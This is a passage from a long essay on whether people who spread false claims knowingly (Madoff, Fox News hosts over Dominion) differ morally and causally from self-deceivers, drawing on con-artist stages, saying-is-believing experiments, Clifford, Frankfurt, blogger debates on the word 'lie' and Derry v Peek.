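These advantages are smaller against some self-deceivers than others. A seller who half suspects that the capsules don't work may avoid the university's test without admitting why, and Trivers thought that the truth remains in the unconscious, where it could steer her away from danger. But she knows only that something may be wrong, while the woman with the trial results in a drawer knows what an investigator would find.

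### The skills of a con artist

A liar who knows the truth can also practise. Konnikova divides the classic con into stages. In the put-up, the con artist chooses a victim and works out what that person wants. In the play, he builds sympathy before he mentions any scheme. In the rope, he persuades the victim, and in the tale, he explains how the victim will profit. Then, in the convincer, he lets the victim win something, such as a small early payout.

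Then, in the breakdown, the victim starts to lose. In the send, he commits more money to rescue what he has already put in, and in the touch, the con artist takes it. The blow-off gets rid of the victim, and the fix keeps him from going to the authorities.

Several stages of the scheme work only if the person running it knows it is false. The swindler pays out early winnings because he expects to take back much more, and he has an explanation ready for the losses because he planned them. A sincere promoter might happen to pay early investors well, but she can't time the payments to draw them in further.

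One of Konnikova's examples shows how closely a con artist can follow the victim's mood. In 2007 the journalist Justin Peters tried to buy airline miles from a supposed pilot on Craigslist. When the payment failed, the pilot went quiet. Peters then sent $700 to a second seller, who had emailed him a copy of a driving licence, but got no miles. The pilot came back, sympathised with him about dishonest people on the internet, and sent a contract to reassure him. Peters wired him $650 and got no miles from him either.

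Some of this ability probably comes from temperament. Konnikova describes a study in which researchers filmed people denying a theft, some truthfully and some falsely. Viewers were most likely to believe those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a personality scale that measures willingness to manipulate others. Preparation also helps. Bond and DePaulo found in 15 studies that judges had slightly more trouble telling lies from truths when the speakers had had time to plan. A con artist who has told the same story a hundred times is far better prepared than those speakers, and has learned from each failure which parts people doubt.

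### Madoff and Gibson

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and, alongside it, a fraudulent investment business. He admitted in court that he put his clients' money in a bank account instead of investing it, paid withdrawals from the same account, and sent out statements listing trades that had never happened. Madoff dated the start of the fraud to the early 1990s, but Konnikova says he went undetected for at least twenty years. By late 2008 the statements showed about $65 billion, most of it invented. Clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had paid in.

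Madoff knew which questions could expose him. In 2005 he coached executives at a fund that had placed billions with him on what to say in a call with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. In 2006 the regulator's investigators asked for his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He later said he had expected to be caught then, since one enquiry to the clearing house would have shown that the shares weren't there. The investigators did not make that enquiry. The analyst Harry Markopolos had been sending the regulator warnings since 2000, based on his calculation that Madoff's steady returns were impossible.

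Madoff ran out of money during the financial crisis, when his clients asked for about $7 billion back. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

Madoff's fraud would not have worked if he had believed his own claims. Someone who sincerely believed in a bad investment strategy would have made real trades and reported real losses, and clients would have left. Madoff could show a profit almost every month only because he made up the figures. But knowing the truth did not help him get out, because a scheme that pays old clients with new clients' deposits collapses as soon as its owner stops running it. He also relied on advisers and fund managers to bring him customers, and many of them seem to have trusted him, so sincere believers did some of the persuading.

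Belle Gibson's fraud was smaller and much shorter. The wellness influencer told her followers that she had terminal brain cancer and was treating it with diet and alternative therapies, and in 2014 she announced further cancers, including in her blood, spleen and uterus. Her app came out in 2013 and her book the following year. Her publisher did not ask for medical evidence. Most people would think it rude to ask a dying woman for her scans, and that reluctance protected Gibson better than acting could.

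Gibson had promised part of her income to charities, and in March 2015 the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* reported that several had not received the money. People then began to doubt her claims of cancer, and a month later she told a magazine that "none of it's true". In 2017 an Australian court fined her A$410,000.

Gibson is a less certain example of a knowing liar than Madoff. In a television interview after the confession, she said that a man with a diagnostic machine had told her she had cancer and that she had believed him. The court found that she had no reasonable basis for thinking so, but that does not establish that she knew she was well. Whatever she believed about her health, though, she was in a position to know whether she had paid the charities.

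The two cases show that a deliberate deceiver can win a large following and, in Madoff's case, keep it for decades. They can't show that liars do better than believers on average, because exposed frauds are a biased sample. Criminal fraud generally requires proof of intent to deceive, so prosecutors seldom charge people who sincerely mislead others. Even if believers outnumbered liars ten to one among people who sell false cures or bad investments, a list of convicted fraudsters would be almost all liars.

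The sample also leaves out the most skilful liars. Konnikova argues that the best cons never reach a court because the victims blame bad luck for their losses. She describes the Texas rancher James Norfleet, who lost $20,000 and then another $25,000 to the same gang in the same scheme because he had not realised the first loss was a fraud. She suggests that if Madoff had died before the financial crisis, his clients might have gone on believing in him for as long as new money came in.

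## The case that audiences decide what advocates come to believe

Madoff's clients wanted safe, steady profits, and Gibson's followers wanted to hear that diet could treat cancer. If enough people want a claim badly enough to pay for it, somebody will make it. On this view, the speaker's state of mind matters less than what the audience rewards. Some of the people who make the claim will have believed it all along, some will come to believe it, and some will lie. The philosopher Williams (2022) develops the theory behind this view in *The marketplace of rationalizations*.

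### How people come to compete in supplying excuses

Economists often treat beliefs as tools for making decisions, useful only if they are accurate. Williams starts from an older idea, which Adam Smith took for granted, that people also value beliefs for personal and social reasons. Thinking well of oneself is pleasant, and an addict who denies having a problem doesn't have to give up the drug. A belief can also help someone persuade others, as Trivers proposed, or show loyalty to a group.

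But people can't believe something just because they want to. No sum of money would get you to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Williams argues that they also need to find reasons that seem to support it. He draws on a review by Ziva Kunda, who ran the caffeine experiment. People overrate themselves much less on traits that have objective measures, for instance, and voters give up a cherished opinion once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. The reasons don't have to be good, because someone who has already reached the conclusion has little cause to check them closely.

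Finding such reasons takes work. An addict usually has to invent his own excuses, but when millions of people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money, attention or admiration by inventing excuses for all of them. A rationalization is a justification found for a conclusion someone already wanted to reach, and Williams calls a setting where people compete to supply them a rationalization market.

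Competition improves the arguments that commentators supply. Williams compares these commentators to defence lawyers, who differ in how well they can argue for a conclusion they did not choose. Audiences can't judge an argument before they hear it, so they look for a commentator with a reputation for good arguments. Demand for these arguments rises when new facts threaten a belief. If historians uncover a massacre, for example, patriots will want someone to explain it away. And since anyone can start a blog or a YouTube channel, a commentator who stops satisfying the audience will soon lose it to somebody else.

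Williams mainly discusses group loyalties, but he suggests that hopeful beliefs about health and investments create markets too. A customer with arthritis would like to believe that a $40 bottle of capsules can help her. The seller gives her reasons to believe it, such as letters from happy customers and the claim that every body is different. If the seller closed her business, the customer could get much the same reasons and capsules from someone else.

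Suppliers don't have to know what they are doing. They usually present themselves as impartial, and many presumably think they are. Williams says that how they understand their own work is "irrelevant" to how the market behaves. That claim is about explaining which arguments get made, and a supplier's beliefs may still affect whether she is to blame or could be talked out of her error.

### The example of political media

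In the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans got their political news from a few broadcasters that presented both sides. Then voters sorted themselves into two parties that were more hostile to each other, cable television and the internet gave them more choice, and in 1987 the government dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air opposing views. Fox News, which launched in the 1990s to serve conservatives, increased its regular audience by about half between 2000 and 2004, while other cable news channels did not grow. In 2006 MSNBC gave up its centrist programming and began trying to attract liberals.

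Most of what these outlets produce is accurate. Newspapers with mainly Democratic readers give more space to scandals involving Republican politicians, and newspapers with Republican readers do the reverse. This is selective evidence use, in which true facts add up to a false picture. A journalist can do it for a whole career without writing a sentence she disbelieves. Outright falsehoods are riskier, because they are useless once the audience recognises them. Williams thinks this is why the radio host Rush Limbaugh spent so much time attacking government, academia, science and the media, which might have corrected him.

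One objection is that people may simply trust outlets that share their outlook, and it makes sense to read a newspaper you think is usually right. Williams replies that partisans will pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which someone looking for the truth would not do. He adds that they hold many of their opinions lightly. Republican voters largely accepted the party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. When a fact-checker corrects a claim that favoured their party, partisans who accept the correction support the party as strongly as before.

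The evidence fits his theory but doesn't rule out others. People may avoid hostile arguments because they find them irritating, and a voter who learns that one charge against an opponent was false may have many other reasons for her vote. The point about trade is the most persuasive because it suggests that voters were protecting their party rather than a particular policy.

Another objection is that owners or political elites decide what the media say. Williams cites a study of American newspapers by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that a paper's political slant followed its readers' politics. Once they allowed for readers and geography, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two chosen at random. Partisan media are also rare in countries where voters are less divided, even though owners there presumably have political views. Williams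 accepts that the media also influence audiences, since an outlet can stir up partisanship and then profit from it.

He calls the article speculative and leaves rigorous tests to later research. The newspaper study is good evidence that audiences shape what journalists publish, but it doesn't show what those journalists believe or how they came to believe it.

### Choosing believers or changing minds

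An audience can end up with sincere advocates in two ways. It can promote people who already believe the claim (selection), or its rewards can change an advocate's mind (conversion).

Suppose 1,000 people would like to be commentators, and a large audience wants to hear a certain false claim. Fifty of the 1,000 already believe it. Of the other 950, 19 are willing to fake it, and the rest refuse or take up another subject. The audience then has 69 commentators, and 50 of them, or about 72 per cent, are sincere, even though only 5 per cent of the original group believed the claim and nobody has changed their mind.

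The result depends heavily on how many people will pretend. Williams accepts Trivers's point that pretending takes effort and risks exposure. A believer avoids both and may do the job for very little. If better pay led 95 of the 950 to pretend, there would be 145 commentators, only about 34 per cent of them sincere. Higher rewards could therefore bring in more liars, even if they made nobody less honest.

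Now suppose that only the original 19 pretend at first, and that after a few years ten of them come to believe what they say. Sixty of the 69 are now sincere, or about 87 per cent. A television viewer can't tell the ten converts from the fifty original believers. To separate selection from conversion, a researcher would need to know what each commentator believed before gaining an audience.

Williams attributes success mostly to selection, in which audiences who want support for a conclusion favour people with the habits of a lawyer or press secretary. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political media reward overconfidence and an unwillingness to admit error, and that pundits' forecasts are often no better than chance. If only selection were at work, a careful person could become an advocate without much danger to her own judgement, though she might not keep the job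 for long. But if advocacy also changes what people believe, she could start out meaning to stay honest and end up believing things she would once have rejected.

### Experiments on saying and believing

The best-known experimental evidence for conversion is a 1978 study by the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes. They gave students a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be read in two ways. For instance, someone who has few contacts and feels no need to rely on anyone could be independent or aloof. Each student had to describe the man, without naming him, to a listener who knew him. The researchers mentioned in passing to some students that the listener liked the man, and to others that the listener disliked him.

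Students who read an essay about a man wrote kinder descriptions of him for listeners who liked him. When the researchers later asked them to recall the essay as exactly as they could, their memories leaned the same way as their descriptions, even after two weeks. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. Students who expected to write a description but never did so did not show this effect, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to bias their memories.

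Many later studies have found the same effect. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine's review *Shared Reality* (2009) lists versions in which people described filmed behaviour or a small group, and one in which eyewitnesses retold an event. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) reported the effect in China, both online and face to face. Most of these experiments use much the same procedure, and many come from Higgins and his collaborators.

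People seem to adopt the account they slant for a listener only when they trust that listener. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) asked 65 students in Cologne to read an essay about a man called Michael, then describe him to another student, Armin, who would try to pick him out from a group. Ten minutes later, the researchers told some students that Armin had recognised Michael and others that he had failed. Two raters then scored how positive each student's memory of the essay was, from −5 to +5. Among students who thought Armin had succeeded, the average was 0.84 if he liked Michael and −0.63 if he didn't. Among those who thought he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

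Simple reward could explain this, since good news might strengthen whatever the student had just said. In their next experiment, the researchers therefore gave no feedback and varied who the listener was. Students' memories shifted toward the listener's view if he belonged to their own group, but not if he was an outsider. Their trust in his judgement of other people accounted for the difference.

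In the 2008 experiments most relevant to grifters, Echterhoff and colleagues offered some students money for a description that suited the listener, and asked others to amuse him with a caricature. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than usual, yet their memories of the essay showed no bias. The researchers conclude that people who go along with someone to get a reward don't come to share that person's view.

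This is evidence against the simplest account of conversion, in which a commentator is paid to make a claim and then comes to believe it. An audience seems more likely to change her mind if she was unsure to begin with, thinks of its members as her own people and respects their judgement. The students had no earlier opinion of Michael and nothing at stake, so a commentator with settled views should be harder to convert. But they described him only once, while a commentator may repeat a claim for years. Debaters can also persuade themselves of positions they were assigned.

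### Palm readers who come to believe in palmistry

The psychologist Ray Hyman came to believe in palm reading because of his customers. As a teenager he earned money from magic and mental shows, and he added palm reading to increase his income. He did not believe in it at first, but he knew he had to look as though he did. Hyman (1977) writes in *Cold Reading* that after a few years he was "a firm believer in palmistry".

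Hyman had what looked like evidence that palmistry worked. In *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, Hyman (2012) explains that he already knew people will accept vague flattery as a description of themselves. But the palmistry books also made specific claims, such as that a break a third of the way along the head line meant a serious illness of the head or brain at about age 30. He was surprised by how often clients told him that such claims were true.

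Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist he respected, suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Hyman tried it, and to his "surprise and horror" the readings succeeded just as well. He switched his university studies from journalism to psychology and spent much of his career investigating why such readings convince people.

A classroom demonstration by the psychologist Bertram Forer in the 1940s helps explain what had happened. Forer gave 39 students the same text, which he had taken mostly from an astrology book. Each student believed it was a personal description based on a psychological test. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5, and 16 of them called it a perfect fit. A palm reader whose clients respond like that will hear every day that his method works. Hyman calls the result a "vicious circle", in which the client's satisfaction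 convinces the reader, whose growing confidence then helps convince the next client.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, proposes a similar process in *Scientific American*. He thinks that psychics, mediums and cult leaders "probably start off aware" that their work involves a little deception, which they excuse as serving a higher cause. In his account, approval from followers then acts on them like a reward in animal training, until they believe that they really can read minds or save humanity. Shermer gives no data for this.

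Hyman's story supports the outcome Shermer describes but suggests a different cause. Praise and fees may have helped, but Hyman's clients also gave him feedback on whether his readings were true. That feedback was worthless, but he couldn't easily see this until he gave wrong readings on purpose. His conversion looks closer to an honest mistake than to self-deception, especially since he dropped the belief as soon as he tested it. The capsule seller also had satisfied customers, but she explained away a failed trial by blaming the dose.

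Hyman is only one case, and he told the story after he had become a prominent sceptic. Nobody knows how many palm readers start as he did, or how many believe in palmistry before their first client. Performers call a psychic who believes in his own powers a "shut-eye", so the type must be familiar to them.

### Audience capture

People who write about online media use the term audience capture for a similar process, in which an advocate's output, and sometimes belief, shifts toward what followers reward. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *on tim pool and ideological capture*, credits the podcaster Eric Weinstein with introducing the term, "at least in this context", and describes the process as a self-reinforcing loop. Singal was trying to explain why the YouTube commentator Tim Pool had made alarming claims, which Singal considered nonsense, about Australia's treatment of remote Indigenous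 communities.

*The Perils of Audience Capture*, by the writer Gurwinder, begins with the standard example, Nicholas Perry, known online as Nikocado Avocado. In 2016 Perry was 24 and posting videos about veganism and playing the violin, which few people watched. A year later he gave up veganism, citing his health, and began to film himself eating while he talked to the camera. These videos found a large audience, which demanded more. He ate bigger and bigger meals and gained a great deal of weight.

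On 6 September 2024 Perry released a video in which he was much thinner. He said he had lost about 250 pounds and had been posting old footage for the previous two years. Tran (2024), in *Second Take*, a column in a Los Angeles student newspaper, took this to show how inauthentic online celebrity can be. Perry did gain the weight, so his followers' demands may well have affected him. But for two years those followers misjudged what he was doing and presumably what he was thinking. Overeating for an audience is also different from coming to believe a false claim because of one.

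The case of Alex Jones, an American broadcaster who promotes conspiracy theories, bears more directly on the question. Jones told his audience that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, in which a gunman killed 20 children and six adults, was a hoax, then partly retracted the claim under growing legal and financial pressure. In *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!*, Jurg, Tuters and Picone (2024) analysed about 1.8 million comments posted on his YouTube channel in 2017. They used a computer to search for patterns, then closely read 1,423 comments that mentioned Sandy Hook, many prompted by a television interview that June in which Megyn Kelly challenged Jones about the hoax claim.

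Many of the commenters were angry with Jones for retreating. Jurg and colleagues compare them to fans who object when a film series breaks its own rules, and argue that such fans shame a commentator into keeping his radical views. The comments are good evidence that this pressure existed but weaker evidence that it worked, since Jones retreated anyway, and they don't show what he believed at any point. He later faced more than $1.4 billion in damages to families of the victims. For a time, at least, the threat of lawsuits seems to have influenced him more than his fans did.

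### What Fox News staff wrote about Dominion

Audience pressure can also make people say, or broadcast, things they don't believe. The best-documented case involves Fox News and the voting-machine maker Dominion Voting Systems. After the American presidential election of 3 November 2020, Trump's lawyers Sidney Powell and Rudy Giuliani said that Dominion's machines had switched votes to Joe Biden. Fox interviewed them repeatedly, and some hosts endorsed their claims. Dominion sued Fox for $1.6 billion in March 2021, and in February 2023 its court filings made public messages that Fox's hosts and executives had sent one another.

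Fox's trouble with its viewers began on election night, when it was the first network to project that Biden would win Arizona. Many viewers were furious, and some switched to Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel that was more willing to question the result. Williams's theory would predict this, because Biden's victory threatened a belief that many viewers wanted to keep, and Newsmax was offering them better reasons to keep it. The host Tucker Carlson warned his producer that Fox was losing its audience's trust and that an alternative like Newsmax "could be devastating to us".

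On 12 November the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich corrected a tweet by Trump about Dominion. "Please get her fired," Carlson wrote to fellow hosts Sean Hannity and Laura Ingraham, adding that the stock price was down. Heinrich had deleted her correction by the next morning. On 18 November Carlson told Ingraham that "Sidney Powell is lying", and Ingraham called Powell "a complete nut". Carlson added that their viewers "are good people and they believe it".

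The next day Rupert Murdoch, who controlled Fox's parent company, watched Giuliani and Powell hold a press conference and called it "really crazy stuff". On 2 December, after a Fox presenter fact-checked some of Trump's claims on air, the network's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, wrote that this "has to stop now". She said the audience was furious and the fact-checking was "bad for business".

Hannity testified that he had not believed Powell's story "for one second". Murdoch said he could have told the network to stop putting Giuliani on air but did not.

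Fox argued that it had reported newsworthy allegations by a president's lawyers and that Dominion had quoted the messages selectively. Carlson had told his viewers on 19 November that Powell had given his programme no evidence, but not that he thought she was lying. In March 2023 the judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false. He left a jury to decide whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored the truth, which is roughly what American law requires a prominent company to prove in a defamation case. On 18 April, just before the trial opened, Fox agreed to pay Dominion $787.5 million. It acknowledged the court's rulings that certain claims were false but did not have to apologise on air.

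The messages are direct evidence only about the people who wrote them. Maria Bartiromo and Lou Dobbs, two hosts who gave Powell sympathetic interviews, may have believed more of her story than Carlson did. Some of the others may have told themselves that an interview was not an endorsement. But several influential people at Fox were knowingly dishonest, even where nobody told a direct lie, because they thought the claims were false, knew that their viewers believed them, and put off correcting them for fear of losing those viewers.

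Fox's output moved toward what its viewers wanted, but the private opinions of Carlson, Ingraham and Hannity did not change. The hosts resembled the students who slanted their descriptions for money and still remembered the original essay. Historians who had only the broadcasts might conclude that all of the hosts believed what they said. Dominion could show otherwise because a court made Fox hand over its private messages, which few grifters have to do.

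## The case that self-deception should be judged like lying

Dominion needed Fox's private messages because American defamation law depends so much on what a speaker believed. Some philosophers and essayists think moral judgement should not depend on this. In their view, a seller who talks herself into a convenient falsehood and repeats it to customers has wronged them much as a liar would.

### Clifford's shipowner

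The English mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief". He imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not well built and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that it may not be safe. An overhaul would be expensive. The doubts make the owner unhappy, so he reminds himself that the ship has come through many storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

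Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths and writes that "the sincerity of his conviction can in no wise help him". The owner had no right to his belief, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely. Clifford thinks the owner is just as guilty in this version, because he did the same thing and was merely lucky that the ship survived.

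This test separates two capsule sellers who are equally sincere. The one who relied on a published trial with a hidden error had a right to her belief, and the one who blamed the dose did not. Even if a better trial later showed that the capsules relieve arthritis, Clifford would still blame the second seller, because she had ignored the evidence she had.

Clifford's claim that the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely is harder to accept than his verdict on the sinking. Most people, and the courts, would punish the owner more severely if his passengers drowned. Clifford also concludes from the case that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The American philosopher William James objected in 1896 that people sometimes face urgent choices that evidence can't settle, such as whether to believe in God, and may then follow their hopes. But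 this objection doesn't help the shipowner, who could have hired an inspector. We can condemn him without accepting Clifford's general rule, because he risked other people's lives on a belief he could have checked.

Clifford's shipowner is easier to blame than the self-deceivers Mele describes. Clifford blames him partly because he had "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". Mele's self-deceivers do nothing so deliberate, and they may never notice their own bias.

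### Frankfurt on not caring what is true

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit" distinguishes liars from bullshitters, his term for speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who declares that God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to mislead anyone about history, and he would say something else if it worked better.

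Frankfurt thinks that people who bullshit for long enough stop paying attention to how things are, while liars have to keep paying attention. He therefore calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He argues for this ranking but gives no data.

According to Prospect's *Tech has an innate problem with bullshitters* (2023), technology entrepreneurs have an unusually strong incentive to talk up their products because they want network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people join. A founder who boasts about her number of users may attract enough new ones to make the boast true, so she has little reason to check it first.

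Frankfurt's description fits the seller who never looked for a trial, but not the one who blamed the dose, since she cares a great deal whether the capsules work and takes them herself. The end of his essay does apply to her, though. He says that people who doubt they can discover the facts often settle for being honest about themselves, which he thinks is a mistake because we don't know our own natures any better than we know the rest of the world. He concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit". When a customer asks about trials and the seller replies that she believes in her capsules with all her heart, she is answering a question about the capsules with information about herself.

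### Whether to call self-deceivers liars

In 2019 a group of bloggers who write about how to reason well argued over whether motivated falsehoods should be called lies. The dispute began when Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI research, published an essay criticising predictions that researchers would build human-level artificial intelligence within 20 years. Taylor observed that optimistic founders attract more money. Her example was the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019.

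Taylor thought most forecasters were hiding the deception from themselves rather than consciously lying, but that the public was still "being duped into believing a lie". AI has advanced quickly since 2019, and the predictions now look much better. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a prediction wrong, just as the shipowner's bad reasoning didn't make his ship unsafe.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in "Against Lie Inflation" that people should keep the word "lie" for falsehoods told knowingly. Everyone reasons with some bias, so a definition that includes biased reasoning would make nearly everyone a liar and the accusation meaningless. He also expected the broader definition to make arguments angrier, because he would listen to someone who said he might be biased but become defensive if the same person called him a liar. Accusers could show that a man had fooled himself,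 call him a liar, and let the audience treat him as though he had done it on purpose. Alexander predicted that people would call their opponents liars and excuse the same behaviour in their friends as ordinary human weakness.

*Detecting and Punishing Unconscious Bias* (Tetlock, Mitchell and Anastasopoulos, 2013) gives that prediction some support. Participants were asked about technology that could detect unconscious biases. Liberals supported using it to find unconscious racism but not unconscious anti-Americanism, and conservatives took the opposite view. Both groups opposed punishing individuals for unconscious bias, but each was willing to punish organisations that failed to use the technology against the bias that group worried about.

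Zack Davis objected that the bad effects of an accusation can't show that it is false. If a man misleads people when he could reasonably have avoided it, he is just as misleading when we use a gentler word for what he did. Alexander answered that people should choose definitions by their effects, just as the designer of a programming language should consider how often users will forget a semicolon. Alexander seems right about definitions, but Davis is right that a listener has the same reason to be careful whichever word she uses.

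Davis also pointed out that people can exploit the ambiguity in the other direction, by calling their lies something milder because "lying" sounds so bad. He quoted a man whose former colleagues told clients that other customers were already using features that didn't exist. The man thought his colleagues had persuaded themselves that this wasn't lying. If "I was only biased" becomes a respectable excuse, people like them will use it.

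Davis also suspected that the usual definition misdescribes most of the behaviour people want to condemn. People often say convenient things without checking them and never consciously plan to deceive anyone. Ben Hoffman, another participant, noted that Alexander had once called such a claim a lie. In 2014 Alexander wrote about a politician who said an opponent had voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 per cent of the time, when the figure covered votes on every subject. Alexander could not know whether the politician had twisted the number on purpose or misread it because the misreading suited him.

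Alexander answered that deliberate lies are common and important, as when guilty defendants say they are innocent. Deliberate deception, unintended deception and complete honesty are three different things. Most people use "lie" only for the first, and the word "bias" already covers the second. He later argued, in *I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, that even misleading news outlets seldom make things up. For example, a Fox News headline accurately reported Senator Rand Paul's claim of statistical fraud in states that Trump had lost. But if misleading journalism contains so few lies, a reader who watches only for lies has very little protection against it.

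Taylor worried mainly about incentives. If people blame only conscious deception, she argued, those who can conveniently forget things and avoid looking at their own motives can deceive others without blame. A critic gave several reasons to blame conscious liars more anyway. A conscious liar can put all his intelligence into the deception and has decided that lying is acceptable, whereas someone who has fooled himself may stop once a friend raises it in private. Self-deception is also hard to tell from an innocent mistake, so anyone who tries to punish it will punish honest people too.

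Taylor agreed that conscious liars can do more damage but doubted that speaking privately to self-deceivers would help much, since people who deceive themselves once nearly always keep doing it. Neither she nor the critic offered data. To show how Taylor's approach would work in practice, the critic suggested that she had unconsciously exaggerated to help her side, and asked whether she really wanted people to say such things to one another. She said she did, and that the critic was right about her.

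The two sides wanted to use the word for different purposes. Taylor and Davis mostly wanted to protect listeners, who will be misled whether or not the speaker knows better. Alexander was mostly thinking about blame, and most people do blame a deliberate deceiver more. A customer deciding whether to buy the capsules needs only the warning, but a judge who might send the seller to prison also needs to know whether the seller meant to deceive.

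### Testing for resistance to correction

A proposal from the same circle avoids the word "lie" and looks at how a speaker reacts to criticism. It counts a statement as deceptive if it gives listeners less accurate expectations, the speaker had the knowledge to avoid this, and the speaker will resist attempts to correct it. The last condition excludes honest mistakes. Someone who says that 57 is prime will take it back as soon as you point out that 57 is 3 times 19. In George Orwell's *1984*, a party member who remembers last week's war against Eurasia will still insist that his country has always been at war with Eastasia. Arguing with him is useless, because he says it out of fear of the secret police.

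This test is attractive because outsiders can apply it without knowing what anyone is thinking. The mistaken capsule seller passes because she would accept the correction. The seller who hid her trial and the one who blamed the dose both fail.

However, people also resist correction when they are right. A doctor who has read the research on vaccines will not change her mind because a stranger sends her a video. The test therefore works only if we can already tell a good correction from a bad one, which is often what the two sides disagree about. A liar can also pass it by conceding to each critic and then repeating the claim to the next customer.

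We could ask the seller before a trial what result would make her stop selling. If she names one, gets that result and keeps selling, we can be fairly sure that she is resisting the evidence, whatever we think of the capsules. She may have a genuine reason that she hadn't thought of beforehand, but that explanation becomes less believable each time she uses it.

Another way to avoid reading minds is to look at a speaker's record. *on lies and liars* defines liars as people who predictably make others more wrong over time, whether or not each statement is technically true. Under this definition a sincere person could be a liar, which Alexander wanted to avoid, but the definition identifies speakers whom a listener should discount.

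A listener can be badly misled without hearing a false statement. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. A reporter flips it ten times, gets three heads and seven tails, and tells you only about the heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If you think you have heard about every flip, you will put the odds at 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If you know that she flipped it ten times and left out the tails, you will put them at 1 to 16, or 6 per cent.

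This example follows *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, which concludes that with enough flips, a reporter whom you wrongly trust to be impartial could make you believe anything. The arithmetic is the same whether she hides the tails deliberately or remembers only the heads. The only difference is that a reporter who hides the tails could tell you about them if you asked.

### True reasons that were not the real ones

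An advocate can also mislead people about why he holds his view. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has worked in the White House, described doing something like this in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He had defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, because he feared that a few companies would become too powerful. He said a $50 trillion OpenAI would be "a really big problem for us". But in his public writing he had tended to stress that open source spreads technology and encourages innovation. He believed these arguments too, and chose them because they would make sense to people at the time.

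An essayist who heard the interview objected that public intellectuals owe their readers more than true statements, and should ask what a reasonable reader would conclude about the world and about the writer's own beliefs. Ball's readers would have concluded that innovation was his main reason, and he could have corrected them with one extra sentence. The essayist didn't accuse Ball of lying or think he meant any harm.

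A looser definition might make Ball's article a lie. *Lying is Bad* (2021) defines a lie as anything you say that would make a listener trust you less if she later learned the whole truth. Some of Ball's readers would trust him less after hearing the interview and others would not mind, so the article would be a lie only to the first group. That is an awkward result for a definition, but it may still be useful for a writer to ask before publishing whether readers would trust him less if they knew the whole truth.

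Ball's defenders could reply that all policy advocates pick the reasons that matter to their audience. A campaigner for cycle lanes might care mostly about the climate but talk to shopkeepers about customers, and few people would call this dishonest.

If a critic showed that open-source AI did little for innovation, he would refute what Ball published but not Ball's own reason for supporting it. Ball might then go on defending open source and seem to be resisting correction, when the critic had never heard the argument he needed to answer. Ball didn't seem dogmatic about it, and told the interviewer that open source might turn out to be a terrible idea. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he has since joined OpenAI to build a team working on its policy for the most advanced AI. People who had read only his arguments about innovation would not have thought to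 ask him how the job fits with his fear of powerful AI companies.

### How the law treats honest but unreasonable belief

Clifford's question came before the English courts in *Derry v Peek* (1889), 12 years after his essay. An Act of Parliament allowed a tramway company in Plymouth to pull its trams with horses, and to use steam only if the Board of Trade, a government department, agreed. The directors assumed the Board would agree and told investors in the prospectus that the company had the right to use steam. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused permission for most of the tramway, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

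The Court of Appeal sided with Peek because the directors had no reasonable grounds for what they said. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed this. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable.

Under this rule, Frankfurt's bullshitter is guilty of fraud, and so is the capsule seller who never looked for a trial. The seller who blamed the dose is not, as long as the court accepts that she believed her claim. Herschell did limit this defence. The more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a court is to accept that anyone held it, and a person who had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them" had no honest belief. Parliament still thought the rule too generous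 to directors. In 1890 it made them liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statements, so investors no longer had to prove intent.

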